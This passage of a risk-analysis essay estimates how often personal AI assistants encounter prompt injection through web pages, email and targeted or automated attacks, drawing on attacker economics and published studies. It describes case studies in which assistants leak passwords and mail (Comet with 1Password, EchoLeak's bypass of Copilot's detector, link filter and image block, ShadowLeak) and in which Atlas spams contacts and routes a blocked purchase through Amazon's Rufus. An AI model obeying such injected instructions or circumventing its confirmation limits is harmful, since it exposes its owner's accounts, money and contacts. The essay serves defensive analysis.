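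Google's view that most authors were running pranks or experiments better fits the evidence for most of these pages. The clearest exception is a scam that Unit 42 reported in December 2025. A page selling "military glasses" contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI advertising reviewer approve it. Some of the text was in other languages, and some appeared only after the page had loaded. The author had reason to put in this much work, because fooling one reviewer could put a fraudulent advertisement in front of a large audience. That makes each success worth far more than a success against one person's assistant. However, Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a reviewer in use.

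Sewani also suggests that similar wording on several sites indicates organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues saw far more repetition, but say their data doesn't show coordination. Attackers copying a well-known phrase from a blog post would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the Google and Forcepoint findings, notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

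These studies describe payloads but do not identify anyone who lost money or data to one. That is only mildly reassuring. In the Comet audit, the attack sent the owner's mail out through a web address while the owner waited for a summary. A real victim might never find out. Payment fraud is easier to notice, but a victim may not realise that a web page caused it.

### How often the ordinary user's assistant would meet one

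The ordinary user's assistant reads 18,250 web pages a year. If those pages were a random sample of the ones that Khodayari and colleagues searched, the calculation would be:

18,250 × (9,676 ÷ 1.2 billion) = about 0.15 encounters a year with any injection

18,250 × (10 ÷ 1.2 billion) = about 0.00015 encounters a year with a data-theft injection

The first figure means one encounter in about seven years, most likely with an instruction to write nonsense. The second means one in about 6,600 years. The second figure may be slightly too high for the sample, because the ten data-theft pages come from the combined collection and some may not be among the 1.2 billion pages.

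Nobody browses at random, and the search missed some injections. Several corrections are needed, and they don't all go in the same direction.

The researchers call their count a lower bound because they searched text for known phrases, which could miss other languages, disguised wording and instructions inside images. The search probably undercounts theft more than pranks. The payload in the Comet audit told the assistant that an article was split across several addresses, and an instruction like that need not contain any stock phrase. The search could miss a thief who copies that method, but it would easily find someone who writes "ignore all previous instructions" as a joke.

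Common Crawl contains little from behind a login and skips most social media. An assistant that uses its owner's accounts reads those pages, and strangers can write on many of them. Google has left social media for a separate study, so how often attacks occur there is not yet known.

A malicious site can show its payload only to AI agents and show everyone else, including Common Crawl, a harmless page. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their data would not reveal this. Hiding a payload this way takes some effort, so it is more likely on sites built to steal than on personal blogs.

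The count weights obscure and popular pages equally. Injection rates were lower on the 10,000 most popular sites and highest on sites ranked between 100,000 and 1 million, so someone who mostly visits well-known sites would encounter fewer injections. However, rates were also raised on some popular job-listing and shopping sites, and an assistant researching an unusual product may open more obscure pages than its owner would.

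The average of 0.15 is also misleading because it combines people with very different exposure. All 9,676 pages belonged to just 285 hosts, so most people would meet no injection for years, while a regular visitor to one of those sites could meet the same one every week.

At least 5,408 of the 12,075 injections were in HTTP headers, which are technical information that a server sends with a page and browsers don't display. An assistant that works from the visible page or its text never reads these headers, so the injections in them don't count as encounters. Excluding them would reduce the 0.15 to roughly 0.08, if the number of pages fell in proportion.

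For theft, the corrections that raise the figure matter more. Suppose the search found only one in every 100 data-theft payloads, and these payloads tripled in the year after October 2025, in line with Google's growth rate. The ordinary user's assistant would then encounter 0.046 a year, or about one every 22 years. If the assistant follows 2 percent of them, half of the resulting actions go through and each successful theft costs $500, as in the earlier illustration, the user's expected loss would be 23 cents a year. The factor of 100 is a guess, but even a factor of 1,000 would give only $2.30 a year.

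This makes the ordinary user's web risk from mass theft look small, unless thieves use the uncounted parts of the web far more than the counted parts. The freelancer can be less sure that her risk is small, because her assistant can make payments and nobody has published a rate for payment payloads. Unit 42 and Sewani show that the rate isn't zero. If it were 100 times the rate for data theft, her assistant would still encounter about 0.015 payment payloads a year.

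### Email

Email suits mass attacks better than web pages do, because the attacker doesn't have to wait for an assistant to visit. Email also has the poorest data of any channel, because only mail providers and companies that filter mail can search millions of inboxes, whereas outsiders can search the public web.

Companies that filter mail have reported cases without saying how common they are. In July 2025, Barracuda reported in *Threat Spotlight* (2025) that its analysts had found harmless-looking emails with hidden prompts for AI assistants. The next month, Apostol (2025) described a Gmail phishing campaign that possibly contained hidden instructions, in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*. The instructions were apparently meant for automated security tools, so they would be a poor guide to how often criminals target personal assistants.

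Barracuda's report of October 2026 is more relevant because it covers a campaign aimed at both the user and the assistant that summarises her inbox. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the sample email had the same address as sender and recipient, came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, so it could get past filters that rely on a sender's reputation. Barracuda also describes an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. The user, not the assistant, would then send the money. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

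The closest thing to provider data comes from Microsoft, and it shows that detection counts can mislead. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* reports on a Microsoft detection rule for invisible characters, which can hide instructions that only an AI model reads. Matches rose sharply on February 9 and stayed high on weekdays for three months. Someone looking only at the number of matches could have mistaken this for a wave of prompt injection.

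Microsoft's researchers examined a sample and found no instructions to assistants. The senders had put invisible characters inside financial words such as "funding" so that spam filters wouldn't recognise the words. This pattern accounted for about 96 percent of the flagged volume. Reports of "hidden text in email" therefore greatly overstate the number of payloads unless someone reads the messages. Email may still contain payloads, because attackers can also hide text with HTML comments, styling or encoding.

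There is no usable rate, so the estimate has to rest on scenarios. If one in every 1,000 outside emails that the assistant reads is phishing, the ordinary user, who gets 14,600 outside emails a year, would get about 15 phishing emails a year, or a little more than one a month. The next step is to estimate how many of those also carry a payload.

| Phishing emails with a payload | Share of all outside email | Encounters a year | Expected yearly loss |
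|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | $0.73 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | $7.30 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 15 | $73 |

The losses use the same illustrative figures as the web estimate. The lowest scenario happens to give almost the same number of encounters as the web calculation, but the email encounters are more dangerous because a payload in a phishing email comes from someone already trying to steal, while most web injections are instructions to do something nonsensical.

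The lowest scenario probably fits 2025 best. Microsoft's sample contained no payloads, and security companies were still reporting individual campaigns as news. For the coming year, the middle scenario is more prudent, because a phisher can add hidden instructions at almost no cost and Barracuda has now described a campaign that did. The highest scenario would require nearly every phisher to adopt the technique, even though filters can learn to block messages for containing hidden text.

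A user can replace the assumed 15 phishing emails a year with her own figure by counting those that got past her filter last month and multiplying by 12. Only the share with payloads would then be a guess. The freelancer should expect a higher count than the ordinary user if her address is on a public website, where anyone collecting addresses can find it. False invoices also suit someone who regularly pays bills.

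## Attacks aimed at one person: who is worth the effort

The translator can count the phishing emails she receives each month, but she can't use that count to estimate how often to expect a targeted attack, because most people never receive one. An attacker who spends time on each victim has to choose victims carefully to make money. This protects most people, but not someone whose former husband wants to read her mail, because he already has a specific target.

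### What an hour per victim costs the attacker

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley compares two attackers with the same budget. Carl attacks everyone at once, and Klara attacks people one at a time. Carl's figures come from a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, it also cost $2,800. For that money, Klara could spend one hour at the minimum wage on each of 386 people, so Carl reaches about 900,000 inboxes for every one of hers. She matches his income only if

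(her success rate ÷ his) × (her gain per victim ÷ his) ≥ 900,000

Herley cites an experiment in which generic phishing emails fooled 16 percent of people and personalised ones fooled 72 percent. At those rates, Klara would succeed 4.5 times as often as Carl, but she would still have to earn 200,000 times as much from each victim. Herley also cites a greeting-card spam campaign that infected about four computers per million emails. If Carl had that success rate and Klara succeeded with one person in ten, she would succeed about 26,000 times as often and need only 35 times his gain per victim. The exact multiple is therefore unreliable, but in both cases Klara needs victims who are worth more than Carl's.

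Competition from mass attackers like Carl makes Klara's position worse over time. They produce so many stolen logins and hijacked computers that the price of each falls, while an hour of her work costs the same as before. She therefore has to look for something Carl can't mass-produce. "Non-scalable attacks have to be selective attacks," Herley said in a talk reported in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010).

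Klara can be selective only if a few people hold most of the value and she can tell who they are. Herley says wealth meets the first condition, since fewer than 2 percent of Americans have above-average wealth. That figure looks low and depends on what one counts as wealth, but his argument holds as long as a few fortunes pull the average far above what most people own. Klara then does best by targeting only the people who have those fortunes. The second condition is harder to meet, because a fortune she can't see from outside doesn't help her choose a target.

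An attack on an assistant differs from Klara's in that the attacker can reuse much of the preparation, which goes into learning how a product behaves. He can apply what he learned to the next person who has the same product, but he still has to find that person.

### Finding 1 person in 10,000

A viable target is a person whom an attacker could compromise and profit from by more than the attack costs. Herley calculates how hard viable targets are to find from two numbers. One is d, the share of the population that is viable. The other is T, the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to break even. If each attack costs $300 and each success brings in $6,000, then T is 1 in 20. If 1 person in 10,000 is viable, the attacker needs some visible sign that satisfies

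share of viable people with the sign ÷ share of other people with it ≥ T ÷ d = (1/20) ÷ (1/10,000) = 500

The sign an attacker uses to pick targets could be a job, a postcode or a combination of details, but it has to be about 500 times more common among people worth attacking than among everyone else.

A city of one million has 100 viable people. If half of them show the sign, the attacker can find 50, who bring in $300,000 at $6,000 each. That pays for 1,000 attacks at $300 each, so he loses money if his list includes more than 950 of the other 999,900 residents. If 1 percent of those residents show the sign, his list grows to about 10,000 names, and he spends $3 million to collect $300,000.

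Few signs are that good. Herley points out that even after decades of research on millions of cases, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times more common among women with breast cancer than among women without it. A criminal has no such records, and he needs data on many viable targets to learn how to recognize them. He can't collect that data until he knows how to find them.

Signs also become less reliable as viable people get rarer. If a set of signs identifies a viable person with 90 percent certainty when 1 in 100 people is viable, Herley says that the certainty falls to 0.09 percent when 1 in 100,000 is viable. His shortcut formula doesn't hold at probabilities as high as 90 percent. The full calculation gives about 0.9 percent, which is still far too low to justify an attack costing $300. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the published version of his paper, adds that a tenfold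 drop in the share of viable people generally hurts the attacker more than tenfold. The attacker has fewer viable people to find and must also apply stricter criteria, which exclude some of them.

Attackers can find worthwhile targets by getting victims to identify themselves. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, explains that the emails are absurd so that sceptical people will ignore them, leaving the scammer to deal only with people likely to pay. An assistant that automatically answers strangers could similarly identify its owner as a target, because the reply shows that software is reading her mail.

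### What an outsider can see of an assistant

Someone who wants to steal from people through their assistants has to know more about them than an ordinary thief does. He has to know not only who is rich, but also who has an assistant and what it can do. If the assistant can only sort mail, he gains nothing unless he can sell what is in the mail.

| What the attacker wants to know | What he can find from outside | What can mislead him |
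|---|---|---|
| Whether she has money | Job title, home address, company records | He can't see her debts or savings |
| Whether she pays bills for work | Her website and professional profiles | An accountant may pay them |
| Which assistant she uses | Her employer's software, her public posts, automatic replies | She may have switched products |
| What the assistant may do | Almost nothing | He may find out only by attacking |

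An attacker can combine signs. Suppose a well-paid job is 25 times more common among viable targets than among other people, and a public post about the right assistant is 20 times more common. If the signs are independent, the combination is 500 times more common among viable targets, which is just enough. But if half of viable targets show each sign, only a quarter show both, so an attacker who requires both misses the other three-quarters.

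The freelancer is easier to assess than the ordinary user. Her website lists her address and services, and anyone can guess that she handles invoices. If she also advertises that an assistant answers enquiries, the attacker has most of the information in the table. But he has little reason to think she is rich, so he can't justify putting much effort into attacking her.

Even a successful attack may not bring in money. Banks reverse many fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit money mules, people who receive the stolen money and send it on by a route that no bank can reverse. Herley says a mule can do this only once or twice before payments start to bounce, and that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. A thief who controls an assistant that can make payments still needs a mule to receive the money. Cryptocurrency largely removes that need,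 because no bank can reverse a completed transfer. Someone known to hold a lot of cryptocurrency is therefore much more likely to be worth attacking than someone with the same sum in a savings account.

All of this assumes that a person does the work. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes human effort as the bottleneck in past cyberattacks, and *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) predicts that language models will make targeted attacks possible at scale. That would lower the cost of each attack and the share that must succeed for the attacks to be profitable.

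### Attackers who don't need a profit

The calculation for choosing targets doesn't apply to an attacker who starts with a particular person in mind, and Herley doesn't say which people are most at risk from such attackers.

Herley discusses one victim of such an attack, the journalist Mat Honan. Attackers spent several hours getting into Honan's Twitter and iTunes accounts, then wiped several of his devices. Honan lost no money directly and thought he had been lucky, because the attackers could have gone on to his bank. Herley thinks Honan was almost certainly wrong, because turning that access into money would have been hard. Herley is probably right about the money, but the attackers still thought the result was worth hours of work, and Honan lost his data.

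An abusive partner already knows most of what a thief would have to research. He may know which assistant his victim uses, when she uses it and what she asks it to do. He may also know the passcode to her phone, in which case he can open her mail without prompt injection. After a separation, once he has lost access to her devices and she has changed her passwords, an email that her assistant will read may be one of the few routes he has left. A stalker who has never met her has the same limited access from the start and knows less about her.

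A business rival might want the translator's client list. He can write a believable enquiry about a large job, which her assistant has to read, and one success could be worth thousands to him. Unlike a criminal abroad, he has a business to lose if someone traces the message to him.

States that pursue journalists or dissidents have money, patience and other methods, including spyware and legal orders. They may still attack a target's assistant because sending an email takes little effort. A journalist can't easily prevent this because she can't ignore strangers, who may be sources. The names of those sources could be worth more to a government than the money in her bank account, and their disclosure can't be undone.

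In all these cases, more people have a motive than will try prompt injection, because attackers use the methods they know and few people know this one. That could change quickly if someone sold it as a service.

### Rates for comparable attacks

Nobody has published a count of targeted attacks on personal AI assistants. The closest figures are for email accounts, which attackers want for some of the same reasons.

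*Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) studied account hijackings that people carried out by hand instead of with a botnet, a network of infected computers. According to USA Today's *Hijackers get up close and personal with hacked accounts* (2014), Google's logs from 2011 to 2014 showed nine such incidents per million users per day, or about one a year for every 300 users.

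That rate counts hijackers who spent time reading a victim's mail once they were in, but some of them may have tricked people at random rather than choosing them beforehand, which would make the rate too high for targeted attacks. It also leaves out failed attempts, which biases it in the other direction. The figure is more than ten years old, and account security has changed since.

In *Hack for Hire*, Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues studied attackers paid to break into a particular person's account. They posed as customers and approached 27 services. Techzine's *Many hacker-for-hire services are scammers or inefficient* reports that ten never replied, twelve replied but never attacked, and five attacked the Gmail accounts the researchers had set up as bait. The researchers traced the other activity of those five and estimated that such attackers target about one in a million Google accounts.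 Sophos' *Most hackers for hire are scammers, research shows* quotes their view that the market is "quite small and niche", with prices commonly above $300.

One in a million is probably too low here. The researchers could trace only the kind of attacker they had managed to hire, so the estimate leaves out people who do the work themselves and governments with their own staff. It also describes a business that charged hundreds of dollars and mostly failed to deliver. Still, the gap between 1 in a million and 1 in 300 fits Herley's argument that starting with a particular victim is uneconomical for most attackers. Most people receive a different kind of attack. *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?*, by Simoiu, Zand and colleagues, measured 1.2 billion attacks on Gmail users and found that campaigns were typically short and, at first glance, indiscriminate.

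Some technology companies warn users whom they believe a state has targeted with spyware. The number of warnings depends on which attacks a company detects and chooses to disclose, so it can't be used to estimate how often people in general are targeted. But a warning is strong evidence that an attacker with resources has already selected the person who receives it, and she should expect the attacker to try her assistant too.

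Stalking surveys have the opposite weakness. They count victims of any kind of stalking, including kinds that take no technical skill, such as following someone home. A survey can therefore suggest how many people belong in the exposed group, but not what share of their stalkers would write a payload. Any figure for that share is a guess, though it is probably small today.

### The Comet and 1Password demonstration

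Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how the firm used a calendar invitation to get into a password manager. The visible part contained ordinary meeting details, and the payload was further down. When the user asked Comet to deal with the meeting, it opened her vault on the 1Password website, revealed a stored username and password, and sent them to the researchers by opening a web address.

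Comet could get into the vault because the user's 1Password browser extension was unlocked and signed her in to the website automatically. In the setup Zenity tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default.

In a second version, Comet also changed the 1Password account password and collected the Secret Key, a code required to sign in on a new device. Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, point out that the extension gives access to only one item at a time and has no command to export the whole vault. That limits the first version but not the second, because someone who takes over the account can read everything in it. According to Zenity, multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, would have kept the attacker out of the account but would not have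 protected the individual passwords that Comet could read.

The researchers extracted Comet's hidden standing instructions, then imitated its internal formatting and the way it represents buttons. They also worked out the steps for 1Password's pages. An attacker could reuse all of this work against another Comet user but would have to adapt it for a different browser.

Zenity reported the problem to both companies on November 3, 2025. 1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability, but by January 30, 2026, it had added a setting to turn off automatic sign-in. Owners can also require confirmation before the extension fills in a password. In February, Perplexity added better detection, stricter confirmation and a way to block the assistant from chosen sites. The site block would have stopped the whole attack, but when Zenity published its findings, owners had to set it up themselves.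 The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that Perplexity turned on one protection for everyone, a block on opening local files, after a related attack. Zenity found a way around that block, and Perplexity fixed it again.

1Password has since designed a different arrangement for Claude. The user approves each request in a separate application, which fills in the password without showing it to the model.

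Zenity reports no real victim. An attacker choosing among strangers would have had trouble finding one, because the victim had to use Comet and 1Password, have the extension unlocked, leave automatic sign-in on and ask the assistant to handle the invitation. If, for illustration, 1 person in 200 uses Comet, 1 in 20 uses 1Password, half of those who use both leave the settings alone and a quarter of those hand over the invitation at the right moment, only 1 person in 32,000 meets all the conditions. The real share may be higher, because 1Password and Perplexity had announced a partnership, so the two products probably share more users than they would by chance. A former partner who had watched the victim use both products would not have to rely on these odds.

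### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. The security firm Aim Security found it in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the attacker needed only to email an employee. He had no account at her company and could not question Copilot himself. Copilot could read her mail and any files she could open.

SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes an attack in which the target didn't have to open the attacker's email. The attack began when she asked Copilot about a subject that the email mentioned. Copilot found the email, followed the instructions in it and put private information into the address of an image in its answer. Her software fetched the image automatically, which sent the information out.

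Aim Security had to get past three of Microsoft's safeguards. Its researchers avoided the injection detector by writing the email as though it were meant for a person. They found a form of link that the link filter missed. Microsoft also blocked images from unapproved sites, so they sent the image request through an approved Microsoft Teams service. The attacker still had to guess what the employee would ask about. SecurityWeek's examples are staff onboarding and leave policies, which somebody at nearly every company asks about.

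The victim's setup was also much easier to guess than in the Comet case. Reddy and Gujral say that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, and colleagues at one company usually have similar settings. An attacker who learned that a company used Copilot therefore knew most of what he needed about every employee's setup.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published in June, and customers didn't have to do anything. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that no attacker had accessed sensitive user data. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, meaning that it affected a real product, not that it had a known victim. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still records no known exploitation against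 customers. It says much the same about ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's research agent when the user had connected Gmail. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it that August.

The lack of known victims is better evidence here than for payloads on web pages, because Microsoft runs the service and can search its own records. But Microsoft has an interest in finding nothing, and an attacker who targeted only a few people would leave few traces.

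### Why a demonstration can't supply the rate

Researchers who demonstrate an attack skip the steps that stop most criminals. They set up the victim's account themselves, so they don't have to search for someone with the right products and settings. They can try a hundred versions without alerting anyone. They also stop once they have the data, while a thief would still have to turn it into money.

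These demonstrations show that the assistant will act on at least one payload under stated conditions, and how bad the result can be. Zenity's work is good evidence that when a password vault is unlocked, one malicious calendar invitation can lead to the loss of every account its owner has.

Publishing a demonstration can also raise or lower the rate of attacks, because the companies fix the flaw but other attackers learn that the general method works. It is more useful for an owner to know when the flaw was fixed and whether she has to turn the fix on herself than to know the demonstration's title.

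### Attempts per year

In this estimate, an attempt is one prepared message that the person's assistant reads, so each attempt counts as one encounter. The expected number of attempts per year is the chance that someone begins an attack on the person that year, multiplied by the number of the attacker's messages that the assistant reads. The ranges below are judgements, guided roughly by the account-hijacking figures.

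| | Chance that an attack begins this year | Messages per attack | Attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 10 | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Freelancer | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 to 10 | 0.0001 to 0.1 |
| Exposed person | 1 in 20 to certain | 2 to 20 | 0.1 to 20 |

The upper limit for an ordinary user is based on the rate of manual hijackings, 1 in 300, and the deliberately pessimistic assumption that about a third of those attackers now go through the assistant. The lower limit is above the hack-for-hire rate because the user might make a personal enemy. If 1 person in 100 has such an enemy in a given year, and 1 in 1,000 of those enemies tries prompt injection, the annual chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000.

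The freelancer's chances are ten times higher because strangers can find her address, see that she handles invoices and send her plausible work enquiries. The factor of ten is a guess, and a freelancer who works under a company name and keeps quiet about her assistant may be hardly more exposed than the ordinary user.

Targeted attacks add little to the ordinary user's expected loss even if they are much more effective than mass ones. Suppose her assistant obeys 20 percent of targeted attacks, compared with 2 percent of mass ones, half of the resulting actions go through, and each success costs her $5,000. At 0.01 attempts a year, her expected yearly loss is $5, less than the $7.30 from mass email in the earlier illustration. On the same assumptions, the expected yearly loss at the freelancer's upper limit is $50.

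The exposed person's range is too wide for an average to be much help. With those probabilities, 0.1 attempts a year means one success in a century, and 20 means two a year. She can narrow the range herself from what she knows about her attacker. If he has already tried to get into her accounts, or if a company has warned her about a state-backed attack, the upper half of the range is more realistic. If he has shown no interest in her accounts and doesn't know that she has an assistant, the lower end is more realistic, at least until he finds out.

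## Personal attacks produced automatically

Attacks divide into mass and targeted because human labour is expensive, and someone has to research each targeted victim, write to them and read their replies. In an automated tailored attack, software does this work, so each additional victim might cost only a few cents. Researchers have shown that software can research people and write to them at that price. There is much less evidence that it can also collect money from them.

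### Broad and deep at once

Nicholas Carlini and his co-authors set out the economics in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. For an attacker who wants money, they calculate

value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a flaw. Developing one costs an attacker the same however few people he reaches, so he needs many victims and a way of making money that works on all of them. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to restore them, suits him because nearly everyone wants their files back. Many victims have something on their computers that they would pay more to protect, but finding it used to take a person hours of reading.

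Carlini and colleagues argue that language models can do this reading, which would let attacks reach many people and still be tailored to each one. Mistakes also matter less to a criminal than to most people who use these models, because if a model gets 10 percent of his victims wrong, he loses about 10 percent of his income.

The researchers tested the idea on the Enron emails, a public collection of half a million messages from the mailboxes of 150 employees of the energy company. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just over 30 percent of what it flagged was wrong. A language model found over 600, with less than 5 percent wrong. The scanning tool cost $1.50 to run on the whole collection, while the cheapest suitable models cost roughly $60 to $100, or 40 to 67 cents per employee. By the paper's calculation, the model is worth the extra money if a password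 sells for more than 40 cents.

A model can also find information that no scanning tool looks for. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone the employee wrote to. The model worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Processing the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars, perhaps $20 or $30 per employee.

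These are 2025 prices. The paper predicts that they will keep falling and reports that GPT-4o mini already found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. The number of passwords is less representative of email today, because people email passwords far less than they did in Enron's time.

The experiment starts after the attacker has the mailbox, so it shows what stolen mail might be worth but not how easy it is to steal. In the profit condition for mass payloads, its results imply a higher V, the gain per success, but no change in the success rate. An attacker who controls someone's assistant may not even have to pay to have the mail read, because he can tell the assistant what to look for and the owner's subscription covers the cost.

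### What people clicked on

Language models were once worse than experts at writing phishing emails. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30 to 44 percent of people clicked on emails written by GPT, while 69 to 79 percent clicked on emails that people wrote using a set of expert rules.

A year later, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, found no gap. Their 101 volunteers, recruited around universities, had given their field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. Software searched the web for information about each person, wrote a profile and wrote an email to match it. The profile was accurate and useful for 88 percent of volunteers and described the wrong person for 4 percent. The researchers took about 34 minutes per person to do the same research and writing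 by hand, while the software cost about 4 cents per email. The study appeared in a journal in June 2026, as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, with the same click rates.

The match with human experts is less impressive than it sounds. The experts wrote one email about research jobs and sent it to everyone in their group, so the study compared personalised emails written by software with a group email written by people. Each group also had only about 25 people, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

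Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran the newest large study, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, as part of the phishing training at a German university with 7,741 employees. Starting with only an email address, their software found public information for about half of the staff and sent personalized emails to 3,310 of them. A senior researcher wrote to another 100 by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

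| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 101 volunteers | 7,741 employees |
| Clicked on a generic email | 12% | 3.7% to 4.1% |
| Clicked on an email that software tailored | 54% | 10.0% |
| Clicked on an email that a person wrote | 54%, one email for the group | 24.2%, one email for each recipient |
| Cost of each automated email | About 4 cents | Under 3 cents |

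The 10 percent figure is probably a better guide for someone who has never agreed to receive anything. It may be somewhat low, because the university had warned its staff that phishing training was coming and the researchers used small models that ran on their own hardware. A person working for seven minutes still did more than twice as well as the software.

Personalisation seems to have raised the click rate by a factor of one and a half to two, less than the near tripling that Czybik and colleagues report. Their comparison is between different kinds of people, because most of those who received a generic email had no public information online, and they clicked less than people who did. The lower estimate is based on people with public information, of whom 5.6 to 7.6 percent clicked on a generic email written by a model and 3.3 to 6.1 percent on one written by a person. These figures are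 rough because they come from groups of about 100.

More information did not help the attacker. Only 6.3 percent of the people with the longest profiles clicked, compared with over 12 percent of the others. The model tended to paraphrase long profiles until few personal details remained, and people with a large public presence may also be warier. The translator can't assume that deleting half the details on her website would make her safer, because a short profile seems to be enough for an attack.

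The lower click rate matters for profits. Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful phish brings in $136 and that 2.35 percent of clicks lead to a successful phish, a rate they took from ordinary online marketing because they found no credible figure for phishing. On those assumptions, an automated email earns about $1.72. An attacker who spent $16,120 developing the software, and whose time is worth the average Russian wage, would break even at about 10,000 targets. With a 10 percent click rate, each email earns 32 cents and the attacker needs around 90,000 targets. An organised group could still reach that many, but the true number is higher because the calculation leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

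### Persuading the owner and misleading the assistant

These click rates can't be used to estimate how likely an assistant is to obey a payload. A person has to notice an email, care about it and believe it before clicking, but an assistant that sorts the inbox reads every message and may obey a sentence that no person would take seriously.

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) shows that how often people fall for phishing is a poor guide to how often email agents do. It cites simulations in which 9 to 20 percent of people fell for phishing, and reports that email agents failed in more than 97 percent of cases under the worst instructions its researchers could construct. The test measured whether agents recognise phishing, which is a different task from resisting a payload.

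Personal details still help someone attacking an assistant, but they affect other parts of the formula. They can get the email past the spam filter, which adds an encounter. Czybik and colleagues tested their emails against the university's commercial filter, which flagged 1 of 3,949. Details can also help at the confirmation step, because the translator is more likely to approve a payment to a real client of hers than to a stranger. The click studies are better evidence about the user's decision than about the assistant's behaviour.

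Tailoring a payload to the assistant itself is harder, because outsiders can rarely see how it is set up. The attacker can partly make up for this by trying different wordings. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs about ten queries to the target agent per test case, whereas training earlier attack models often took tens of thousands.

### Messages from a friend's account

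An attacker can also avoid researching each target by sending messages from the account of someone the targets know. Zenity's *Grand Theft Atlas* describes a demonstration with ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent. The researchers left a comment under a popular post on X. When a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter from that thread, the comment led it to the researchers' website. Atlas then opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was logged in, and sent a phishing message to every contact. Atlas was under standing instructions to ask before sending messages, but the researchers got around them.

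According to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*, the message asked each contact to sign up for the newsletter too. Everyone got the same text, so software had not tailored it to individual contacts. The attack began as a mass-distributed payload, and the sender's name was its only personal element.

The encounter rate now depends on other people's assistants. Suppose the translator has 200 contacts, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of owning an assistant that an attacker uses to message everyone that person knows. She would receive 0.2 such messages a year, several times more than the 0.046 data-theft payloads in the earlier web estimate. Restricting her assistant to people she knows would not keep these messages out. They may also reach an assistant that she never connected to WhatsApp. *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić,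 2026) reports that instructions in a notification can take over Gemini on an Android phone.

Whether such an attack keeps spreading depends on how many new victims each victim produces:

new victims = contacts × share with a vulnerable assistant that reads the message × probability that it obeys × probability that nothing stops it

In two examples with invented figures, each victim has 200 contacts and half of the actions that obeying assistants attempt go through. If 3 percent of contacts use a vulnerable assistant and it obeys 2 percent of the time, each victim produces an average of 0.06 new victims and the attack dies out. If 15 percent use one and it obeys 10 percent of the time, each victim produces 1.5 new victims, and the number grows until the assistant's maker or WhatsApp steps in. Gulf News describes adoption of AI browsers as modest, partly because they are slow, so the lower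 adoption figure is more realistic for now.

Criminals already spread malware through trusted contacts. Trend Micro describes a campaign in which people received malicious WhatsApp attachments from contacts they trusted. Sophos' *WhatsApp compromise leads to Astaroth deployment* describes malware that hijacked WhatsApp Web sessions, collected the victims' contacts and helped to send them spam. Both campaigns targeted people and their computers. They show that attackers find this method useful, but neither they nor Zenity's demonstration provides a rate for attacks on assistants.

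In a separate test, Atlas put a tablet in the user's Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the researchers' own. A limit in the browser's code stopped it from pressing the final purchase button, and the researchers tried for a couple of days to get past this limit but failed. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus, which they had not attacked, treated the request as the customer's and placed it.

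The limit in code worked and the written instruction about messages did not, but the limit covered only one way of buying. An owner who has blocked her assistant from paying should therefore check whether any shop where she stays logged in has its own assistant that can pay for her. In the formula, Rufus raised the probability that nothing stops the action.

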